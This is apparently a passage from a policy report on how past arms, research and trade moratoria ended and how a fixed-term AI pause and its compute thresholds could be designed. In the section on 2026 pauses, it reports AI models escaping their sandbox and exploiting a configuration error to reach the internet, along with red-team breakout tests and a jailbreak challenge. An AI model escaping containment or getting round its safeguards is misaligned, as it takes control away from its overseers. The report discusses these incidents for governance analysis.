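Kennedy's explanation of why a pause favoured one side is useful for later agreements. Some advisers wanted another moratorium, with American tests ready if the Soviet Union cheated. Kennedy replied that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never happen, or keep large laboratories on standby for years. A secretive government, he said, could prepare during the pause and then test when it chose. He concluded that the United States knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

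Kennedy had an interest in that account because he was justifying his own tests, and the United States had also continued its weapons research. The account still shaped policy, and in January 1963 Kennedy postponed some tests during talks but kept the test programme ready and ruled out another indefinite moratorium (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

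In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to the *Limited Test Ban Treaty* page at atomicarchive.com, public alarm over fallout forced the negotiations. Underground testing, the hardest kind to detect from a distance, remained legal. The moratorium led to rules only after both sides had resumed testing, and those rules covered less than the moratorium had.

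### Two pauses on virus research

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The results might help health agencies spot a dangerous natural strain, but an accident or misuse could start a pandemic.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on work that could make the virus more transmissible. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and for governments and others to debate the rules. They would have been free to resume on day 61. In February, however, a meeting at the World Health Organization recommended a longer pause, and the researchers agreed, without a new end date being set.

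The researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013, about a year after it began, but only in countries that had settled their safety and funding conditions. Researchers in the United States, or elsewhere with US funding, were to wait until the US government had decided on its own conditions. It had issued a policy in March 2012 on research with a potential for misuse, and it published specific criteria for funding H5N1 work in February 2013.

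The White House announced the second pause on 17 October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The pause had no end date and would last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a policy. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let ten of them resume.

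The funding pause lasted more than three years. An advisory board reported in 2016, the White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review procedure that December. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause the same day. Under the procedure, a panel would review proposals to create or enhance potential pandemic pathogens before the department funded them.

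Both pauses therefore ended with rules in place, though some rules were better than others. Critics said the 2017 procedure was secretive and covered too few projects, and the government later broadened it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind again until a stricter policy was ready. The government could enforce the 2014 pause simply by withholding its own money, but this gave it no control over privately funded laboratories or foreign ones that took no American grants.

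### The Iran nuclear deal's staggered dates and its snapback

Iran's duties under the July 2015 nuclear deal were set to last for different periods. For ten years Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the spinning machines that concentrate the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. For fifteen years it could not enrich uranium beyond 3.67 percent or keep more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Monitoring would last twenty years for centrifuge production and twenty-five for uranium supplies. The US government estimated that these limits would lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

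Because the centrifuge limit would expire first, breakout time would start to shrink after about a decade, though inspections would continue. Supporters thought a decade of restraint was worth having and that monitoring would give warning afterwards. Opponents thought Iran only needed to wait. President Trump cited the expiring limits among his reasons for leaving the deal in May 2018.

Iran kept to the limits for a year after that and then abandoned them in stages. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that by June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. By then Iran had long since stopped observing the ten-year centrifuge limit, which was due to end in January 2026.

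A different clause was still alive. UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, had lifted earlier UN sanctions, and it contained a procedure for bringing them back, known as snapback. It worked as follows:

- A state taking part in the deal notified the Council that another party was failing significantly to perform its commitments.
- The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted.
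- If it adopted none, the old sanctions returned automatically.

Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions on Iran. Under the nuclear deal, however, the Council would vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a single Western veto could restore the sanctions and neither Russia nor China could prevent it. The United States tried to use this procedure in 2020, but most Council members held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal.

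The snapback power was due to expire with the resolution on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany offered to extend it by up to six months if Iran returned to talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had since cut back its cooperation with inspectors. The three governments were not satisfied with Iran's response and gave notice on 28 August, seven weeks before the power was due to expire.

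On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions relief failed in the Council, with four of the nine votes it needed. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which also got four votes. The sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China denied that the notice was valid, and in October they declared that the original resolution had ended on schedule. UN members still disagree about whether the sanctions are legally in force.

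As its drafters had intended, no veto blocked the clause. But because it was due to expire, the three governments had to decide whether to use it before then. If they had waited until November to see how diplomacy developed, they would have had nothing left to threaten with. In November Iran ended an inspection arrangement it had reached with the agency only in September.

### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years. The parties could extend it once, by up to five years, and could replace it sooner with another treaty.

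In 2020 the Trump administration held back the extension of New START to press for a freeze on all warheads and for China to join the talks. China refused, and Russia did not accept the American terms for verifying a freeze. After President Biden took office, the two governments agreed on the full five years and completed the extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. This used up the only extension the treaty allowed, while the main disputes remained unresolved.

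On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia blocked their return. On 21 February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He accused the United States of helping Ukraine attack Russian strategic air bases, and Finke notes that Russia also accused the United States of breaching it.

New START had a supreme-interests clause that allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, but no clause on suspension. When Russia suspended its participation, it stopped accepting inspections and sending data but said it would respect the numerical limits until the treaty expired. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data and refusing inspections. Both sides apparently stayed near the caps, though American officials could no longer confirm the Russian numbers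 through on-site inspections.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's caps for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump called it a good idea, but his administration did not formally accept, and he later said he preferred a new, modernised treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, ending the last binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals. The end date alone cannot explain this outcome, because verification had failed three years earlier.

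### The WTO's moratorium on digital customs duties

In May 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization declared that they would continue not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions", such as downloaded software. This moratorium ran only until their next ministerial conference. Ministers have met roughly every two years, and they could renew the moratorium only by consensus, so one member's objection could end it.

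Members repeatedly renewed the moratorium. The conferences of 1999 and 2003 ended without a decision, which left its status in doubt, but governments did not rush to impose duties and ministers later renewed the promise. The moratorium cost most members little at first, because few could tax a download at the border and nobody had defined exactly what an electronic transmission was.

As more trade moved online, some countries began to oppose the moratorium. India and South Africa argued that it deprived developing countries of revenue and of a tool for building their own digital industries. Supporters, including the United States and the European Union, replied that duties would raise costs for businesses in developing countries. In 2018 Indonesia added software and other digital goods to its tariff schedule at a rate of zero, which gave it a legal basis for charging duties if the moratorium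 ended.

Members with little interest in digital duties could also withhold consent to win concessions elsewhere, such as on farm trade. In March 2024 ministers renewed the moratorium until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came earlier, and stated that it would then expire, so extending it would require a new consensus. Governments had renewed the moratorium for a quarter of a century, but businesses could never be sure of it for more than two years at a time.

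### How the endings differed

| Limit | Term | Rule at expiry | As the date approached | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon bombing, 1899 | 5 years | Lapse | No conference met before the ban ran out | Leading air powers refused renewal in 1907 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | To end of 1936 | Continuation, but one notice ended it for all | Japan gave notice two days before the deadline | A partial successor without Japan, and new battleships |
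| Nuclear test moratorium | 1 year, extended by 2 months | Lapse of the US pledge | Washington promised only to announce new tests | 20 more months without tests, then a large Soviet series |
| H5N1 pause, 2012 | 60 days | Lapse | Researchers prolonged it without a date | Work resumed after a year, where governments had set conditions |
| US virus funding pause, 2014 | Until a policy existed | None needed | Agencies exempted some projects | Funding resumed in 2017 under a review procedure |
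| Iran deal | 10 to 25 years, by duty | Lapse, with snapback until October 2025 | Three European states used snapback before it expired | UN sanctions returned, with their validity in dispute |
| New START | 10 years plus one extension of 5 | Lapse | Russia suspended, then offered an informal extra year | Expiry in 2026 without a successor |
| WTO digital duties | To the next conference | Lapse | Opponents bargained over each renewal | Repeated renewals, the 2024 one to March 2026 at latest |

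Rearmament followed the end of a limit most clearly in the naval and nuclear-testing cases, and in both, preparation began before the limit ended. Japan was designing *Yamato* at about the time it gave notice, and the Soviet Union had prepared its tests for months during the moratorium. A notice period therefore protects the other parties much less if it doesn't restrict design work and preparation. The expiry date was not the main cause in either case. Japan wanted to be rid of the ratios and would have had a strong motive to leave or cheat even under a permanent treaty, while the Soviet Union resumed testing well after the American pledge had expired.

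States that expected to gain from a technology were the least willing to renew a limit on it. France, Germany and Russia had aircraft in 1907, while Britain and the United States had hardly any. This fits the earlier argument that a government expecting to pull ahead prefers an early end date. The five-year term may still have been sensible, since a permanent ban could have attracted fewer members in 1899 and would have faced the same pressure.

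Renewal was routine only for the moratorium on digital duties, which required no inspections and put no member at a military disadvantage. Once members disagreed about its benefits, they could use each renewal as leverage because it needed consensus. Governments also used extension as leverage with New START in 2020 and in the European offer to Iran in 2025, but threatening to let something lapse did not win them the concessions they wanted. The non-nuclear states at least won promises when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for extension in 1995.

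Only the virus pauses led directly to rules. In 2012, researchers set a deadline in days, found that the policy work took longer, and replaced the deadline with a condition. The US government used a condition from the start in 2014, and it took three years to satisfy. In both cases a small group could make the decision, and a few funders could enforce most of it. Rival governments that suspect each other of preparing in secret have neither advantage, so these two pauses are a weak guide to how an AI pause between them would end.

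## How could a fixed-term AI pause end?

No group of governments has agreed to pause AI development, so the nearest examples are appeals for a pause and companies' self-imposed pauses. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to write shared safety rules in that time, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, so nobody had to decide how to end one.

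Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the 2023 idea of a pause "made little sense back then" because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. By September 2026 he believed that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. He set no end date and did not ask for a halt. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he prefers checkpoints, which would let developers take a model past a defined capability threshold only with evidence that it had specific safety properties.

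### What ended the pauses of 2026

In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running it safely (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had stopped some reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

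In September another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI itself decided when its systems were safe enough to resume. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety research groups, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but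 they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. If it is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay (UNN, 2026, *Anthropic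 took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*), so the end of the pause depends on the company's own judgement as well as the date.

It is hard to tell from the announcement how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had finished pre-training one generation of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. METR, which agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices, may be able to check this.

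Anthropic also adopted a recurring pause. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. UNN reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days and attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competitive pressure.

### Finke's four tests

A company can end its own pause when it is satisfied. Rival states would need a condition that they all accept, and Finke has examined in most detail what it might be. He proposes four tests for a relaxation condition:

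- Accuracy is how well the condition captures whether the risks have really fallen. It has to hold up when companies try to satisfy the wording without the substance, and when somebody else tries to keep the limit in place after it has become unnecessary.
- Verifiability requires that everyone can tell when the condition has been met, from evidence that all the parties trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty means that a government that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out.
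- Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking depends on his assumption that governments would fear advanced AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and would expect large economic gains from it. Governments that feared AI less would care more about sovereignty. Washington insists that its talks with China must not become global governance, which suggests that its present position is closer to that of these less fearful governments.

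He then grades seven options. The grades are his own judgments, not measurements.

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
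| A jointly run global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Finke's text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, although his table gives it a medium.

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer. A pause could instead end when AI incidents become rare enough, and counting them is also fairly easy. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause incidents deliberately, and a year with few incidents among capped systems is weak evidence that uncapped ones would be safe. The pause could also end when a jointly run global project is in place, which would let the parties control the pace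 of development together. But if the treaty required a particular state to take part, that state could prolong the pause by staying out.

Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, gets a high grade for accuracy, though it is hard to write into an agreement. The parties could ask a council of experts whether ending the agreement would make a catastrophe substantially more likely over, say, 25 years. But governments might weigh the dangers differently and refuse to be bound by the council's answer.

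A narrower technical test would leave less to argue about, but it could mislead. Finke describes a 2025 trial in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded on individual test cases, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Treaty members who had relied on the first result would have overestimated the safeguards.

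### Five years plus two, or no end date

Finke recommends waiting to set the conditions for relaxing a pause's limits, because nobody can yet write good ones. He takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to do research before committing to limits. But he argues that AI moves too fast to delay the limits as well, so they should apply from the first day.

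The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would draft conditions that address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would have to accept the conditions, though Finke suggests the agreement could require only a chosen group of them to do so. If they had not agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events.

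The plan has two gaps. Finke gives later specification no grade for accuracy, the test he considers most important, because that depends on what the organisation eventually proposes. He also does not say what happens if the parties agree on neither conditions nor an extension. Since the agreement is meant to end after five years, it would presumably lapse. A government that wanted to escape the cap could then reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension.

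The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would instead halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The halt would last as long as safety requires, "potentially decades". The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. The parties can change the thresholds. According to Finke's summary, the conditions for ending the halt include an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.

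Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a similar open-ended ban that an international agency could lift on "compelling evidence" that it could build such systems safely. Neither draft sets an end date that the parties could wait for. But a government that comes to believe the danger has passed must persuade the other parties or an agency to lift the ban, and it may be tempted to cheat if it fails.

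### What builds up during the pause

AI can keep improving under a compute cap because developers learn to use computation more efficiently. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run in 2033 would achieve what would have taken 243 times as much computation in 2028. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the largest run allowed in 2033 would therefore match a 2028 run of about 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP. To match the best model that the cap allowed in 2028, a developer in 2033 would need only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025.

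The growth rate is uncertain, and small differences compound. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years the range becomes enormous:

| Computation needed halves every | Efficiency gain per year | Gain after five years |
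|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | About 20 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | About 180 times |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 243 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | About 4,100 times |

These estimates come from two language benchmarks and leave out gains from training after pre-training. They also come from years when researchers could run ever larger experiments. A cap might slow the discovery of better methods, though AI systems that help with research might speed it up.

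Because gains compound, limits on research would reduce the total gain much more than the yearly gain. If they doubled the time that each halving takes, the yearly gain would fall from a factor of 3 to about 1.7, and the gain after five years from 243 to about 16. However, research is harder to monitor than chips. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, whereas Scher and colleagues would rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers to learn whether researchers were pursuing banned ideas.

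Chips can also accumulate during a pause. Companies would keep buying them to run existing AI systems, which the institute's draft allows, and the same chips could later train larger models. Efficiency gains appear gradually during the pause because developers can use them under the cap, but accumulated chips have their effect when the cap ends and developers can combine them in one very large training run. Scher and colleagues propose locating existing chips, tracking new ones and monitoring their use. This would show how many chips had accumulated, but would not by itself stop the number from growing.

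Preparation also builds up during a pause. Finke points out that developers who are confident the parties will not renew can use the last months to get ready for larger projects. They might collect data, hire researchers and test training methods on small models, much as the Soviet Union prepared its nuclear tests during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Finke suggests that the agreement might have to restrict preparation too, which would make it harder to enforce. Anthropic's delay is a small example. The company is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

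### How likely must renewal be?

The last-year problem described earlier also applies to a pause. If everyone knows that the pause will end for good on a fixed date, compliance unravels from the last year back to the first. The possibility of renewal can prevent this, because violating the pause then puts its renewal at risk.

Suppose the pause comes up for renewal every year, and let *p* be the chance, as a state sees it, that the parties renew. In the game described earlier, a state complies if its discount factor *d* is at least 0.5. Now it can count on next year's cooperation only with probability *p*, so the condition becomes

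*d* × *p* ≥ 0.5

For a state with a discount factor of 0.7, the yearly chance of renewal, *p*, must be at least 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, which is a demanding requirement. Even with exactly that chance, the pause would last only three and a half years on average.

Longer terms make compliance easier, because each renewal then secures more years of cooperation. The same game, with the same discount factor, gives these minimum chances for a state that is tempted to cheat in the last year of a term:

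| Length of each term | Chance of renewal needed |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 71% |
| 2 years | 60% |
| 5 years | 47% |
| One decision to renew for good | 43% |

By this reasoning, a single extension with a firm end, like New START's, only postpones the last year. If nothing could follow the two extra years in Finke's plan, the parties would know that the seventh year was the last. The plan avoids this only if they expect to agree eventually on conditions for relaxing its limits, because the agreement would then continue with higher ones. No renewal clause can deter cheating if the gain is large enough. If the payoff from being the only one to cheat were 9 instead of 5, as in the earlier example of a breakthrough, a state with a discount factor of 0.7 would cheat even if renewal were certain.

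The calculation also treats renewal as a matter of chance, although the parties decide it. A government that secretly intends to refuse knows that its *p* is zero, while the others may still believe it is 0.8. They might suspect the refusal if they see large purchases of chips shortly before the end date.

### Time for safety work, or a postponed race?

Amodei argues for slowing down because current models are now good enough to learn from. He calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He would use the time to improve security and operations, and to work on alignment, interpretability (research into what happens inside a model) and testing. His argument gets some support from OpenAI's 11 days in September, when the company found and fixed flaws that had let agents escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. But fixing known kinds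 of software flaw is easier than making a more capable system trustworthy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

Sceptics reply that a pause only postpones the race. This argument is most convincing when some competitors keep going. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he argues for slowing it. He also wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

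By a rough calculation, a five-year universal cap on training computation might delay AI progress, measured in effective computation, by about 2.8 years. Suppose that efficiency triples every year and that, without the cap, developers would also quadruple the computation in their largest training runs each year. Effective computation would then grow threefold a year with the cap and twelvefold without it. Five years under the cap would bring a 243-fold increase, which uncapped developers would have reached in about 2.2 years.

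Whether that gain outlasts the cap depends on how many chips companies have when it ends. If they had accumulated as many as they would have without the cap, they could immediately start training runs about a thousand times larger than the cap and recover most of the lost time within months. Safety researchers would have had extra years to work, but would then face several years of progress at once, with little chance to study the intermediate models. If the parties had limited chip production, or raised the cap in steps as Finke envisages, more of the delay would remain and researchers could test each generation of models before the next.

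## How can limits be updated without renegotiating the whole agreement?

Someone must have the authority to raise a compute cap in steps, or to lower it as training methods improve. If every change is an amendment, governments must negotiate a new text and then ratify it, which in many countries requires a parliamentary vote.

Many treaties avoid full renegotiation by separating core duties from technical details. The core duties, such as a promise not to make chemical weapons, go in the main text, which only an amendment can change. Lists, numbers and measurement methods go in annexes that the parties or a smaller body can change more quickly. In the imaginary treaty, the duty to obey the cap would be in the main text and the figure of 10^27 FLOP in an annex. States consent to the quicker procedure when they join, so a later change can bind them without a new ratification.

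### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. At least every four years its parties assess the limits with the help of expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. They can then make an "adjustment", which changes the size or timing of the cuts for a substance that the Protocol already covers. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment six months before the parties meet to consider it. The parties try to reach consensus and can vote if they fail. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

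Under the original 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol, changing the limits required a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which protected the largest consumers (UN Environment Programme, *Article 2*). A 1990 amendment replaced the consumption test with separate majorities among developing and industrial countries. In practice, the parties have always agreed by consensus.

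CFC-12, a coolant in refrigerators and car air conditioners, shows how far adjustments can go. In 1987 the parties planned only to halve its use. They then changed the schedule twice within about five years:

| Meeting | Consumption allowed in industrial countries, as a share of 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
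| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

The London schedule dropped the small cut due in 1993 in exchange for much deeper cuts later. It also committed the parties to meet again in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule" (copy in Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). At that meeting they brought the phase-out forward by four years. Developing countries had until 2010, and the parties could exempt uses they agreed were essential.

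The London meeting also adopted an amendment, which brought more chemicals under the Protocol, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride. The adjustments took effect in March 1991, after about eight months, and bound all parties. The amendment took effect in August 1992 and bound only the parties that ratified it. By the end of July 1993, 65 had done so, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The handbook's editors had to print the old passages in square brackets beside the new ones because parties now had different duties.

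The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, the latest in 2018, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The procedure helped by sparing governments the wait for ratification. Most governments also wanted faster cuts, because scientists became surer that CFCs were destroying ozone, chemical companies developed substitutes, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the change. There may be no similar substitute for a very large AI training run, so governments could disagree much more about lowering a compute cap.

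### Adding Novichok to the chemical weapons list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an annex with three schedules of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Amending the main text requires a conference at which no party votes against the change, followed by ratification by every party that voted for it. Technical changes to the annex follow a simpler procedure:

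- A party sends its proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to assess the consequences.
- The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members, must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
- If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
- If any party objects, the annual conference of all the parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.
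- An approved change normally binds every party 180 days after the official notice.

Silence therefore counts as consent, and a single objection delays a change but cannot block it.

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did not change its list of controlled chemicals for more than two decades. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Soviet-developed Novichok nerve agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents to the list, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reports that Russia objected at first but relented after making its own proposal. The parties' conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes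 took effect in June 2020, almost twenty months after the first proposal.

That delay did limited harm because the Convention bans using any chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The Salisbury attack was already a breach, as Chemistry World explained when the conference adopted the changes. Listing Novichok gave the OPCW the right to monitor stocks of it and purchases of its ingredients.

Slow updates weaken a compute cap more because the number defines what is forbidden. If better methods make a system below the cap dangerous, developers can lawfully train it until the parties change the number. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this by also forbidding the development of superintelligence "by any means". That ban would not go out of date, but inspectors can count computing operations far more easily than they can judge whether a project is heading towards superintelligence.

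### Review conferences without the power to change the rules

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention have no quick procedure for updating their limits. Their members hold review conferences about every five years and by custom decide by consensus, but even a successful conference does not amend the treaty. The nuclear treaty's 2015 conference ended without an agreed document, and so did the next one, in 2022, when Russia blocked the text over passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

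Amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty is even harder. An amendment needs approval from a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It then binds only the states that ratify it. The parties have never amended the treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so its members have not needed to list every new organism. Review conferences have repeatedly confirmed that the ban covers new scientific developments. The 1986 conference also set up a yearly exchange of information about laboratories and disease outbreaks, but the exchange is not legally binding and many members do not take part. The Convention has no inspectorate to apply the ban to new technology. Its broad wording has therefore kept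 the ban's scope up to date, but review conferences, which need consensus, have struggled to agree on ways to check compliance.

States that have no regular way to learn how an agreement is working and adjust it may not change it until it has hurt them. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson 2018) studied bilateral investment treaties, in which two governments promise to protect each other's investors. These treaties often let a foreign investor take the host government to arbitration. The paper argues that governments renegotiate when they learn new information about the legal and political consequences of their commitments, and that they learn most from arbitration cases. An original data set of renegotiated treaties supported the argument.

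Renegotiating after a lost lawsuit fits Koremenos's view that parties discover an agreement's quality by using it. However, losing gives a government a grievance, so it may renegotiate because it was hurt rather than because it learned something it could not have predicted. A treaty between two states is also easier to reopen than one between a hundred. For AI, the equivalent of a lawsuit might be a serious accident, and the parties would do better to learn from tests before one happens.

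### Who could change an AI threshold?

Scher and colleagues provide for such tests in their draft. A technical body may require evaluations of any model that developers train within the limits, and the results help it judge whether the limits need revision. Inspectors would then know what a system trained with, say, 10^23 FLOP can do in the year they test it. The draft's other provisions say who may act on that knowledge:

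- The technical body, through its Director-General, proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguards. Every member of the Executive Council can veto its decisions. At first the Council consists only of the United States and China.
- In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the computing thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts thirty days and then lapses unless the Council approves it.
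- Amendments to the main text take effect once the Council agrees by consensus. Other parties may suggest amendments, but the Council need not adopt them.
- Every three years the Council holds a review conference to which it invites all the parties. Scher and colleagues suggest that AI may change too fast for even that interval.

The thirty-day power is the draft's most useful addition to the older procedures. Neither the ozone treaty nor the chemical weapons treaty lets an official tighten a limit immediately. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If a similar discovery became public, the Director-General could compensate by lowering the threshold for banned training from 10^24 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^23 on the same day.

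But small chip clusters could reach a lower compute limit much sooner. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, a powerful Nvidia model, unmonitored, partly because such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. It could reach 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in a little over three months. The Director-General would probably have to lower the unmonitored cluster size too, and inspectors would then have to find many more small owners. Bringing these owners under surveillance would be a political decision, even though the change appears technical.

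An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it. If the discovery had put American laboratories ahead, Washington could refuse to approve the lower threshold, and the old one would return. The draft does not make clear whether either country could use its general veto to cancel the change before the thirty days are over.

The draft is much stricter than the Montreal Protocol for every party except the United States and China. A state that joined the ozone treaty could decline to ratify an amendment, and it had a vote on adjustments. Under the AI draft, the United States and China could rewrite the treaty for everyone else. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council as a way to keep the agreement responsive, and they allow for its expansion. But a middle-sized country with a growing AI industry might hesitate to give two competitors that power.

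The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold that officials can change. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers may still train such models, but they must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

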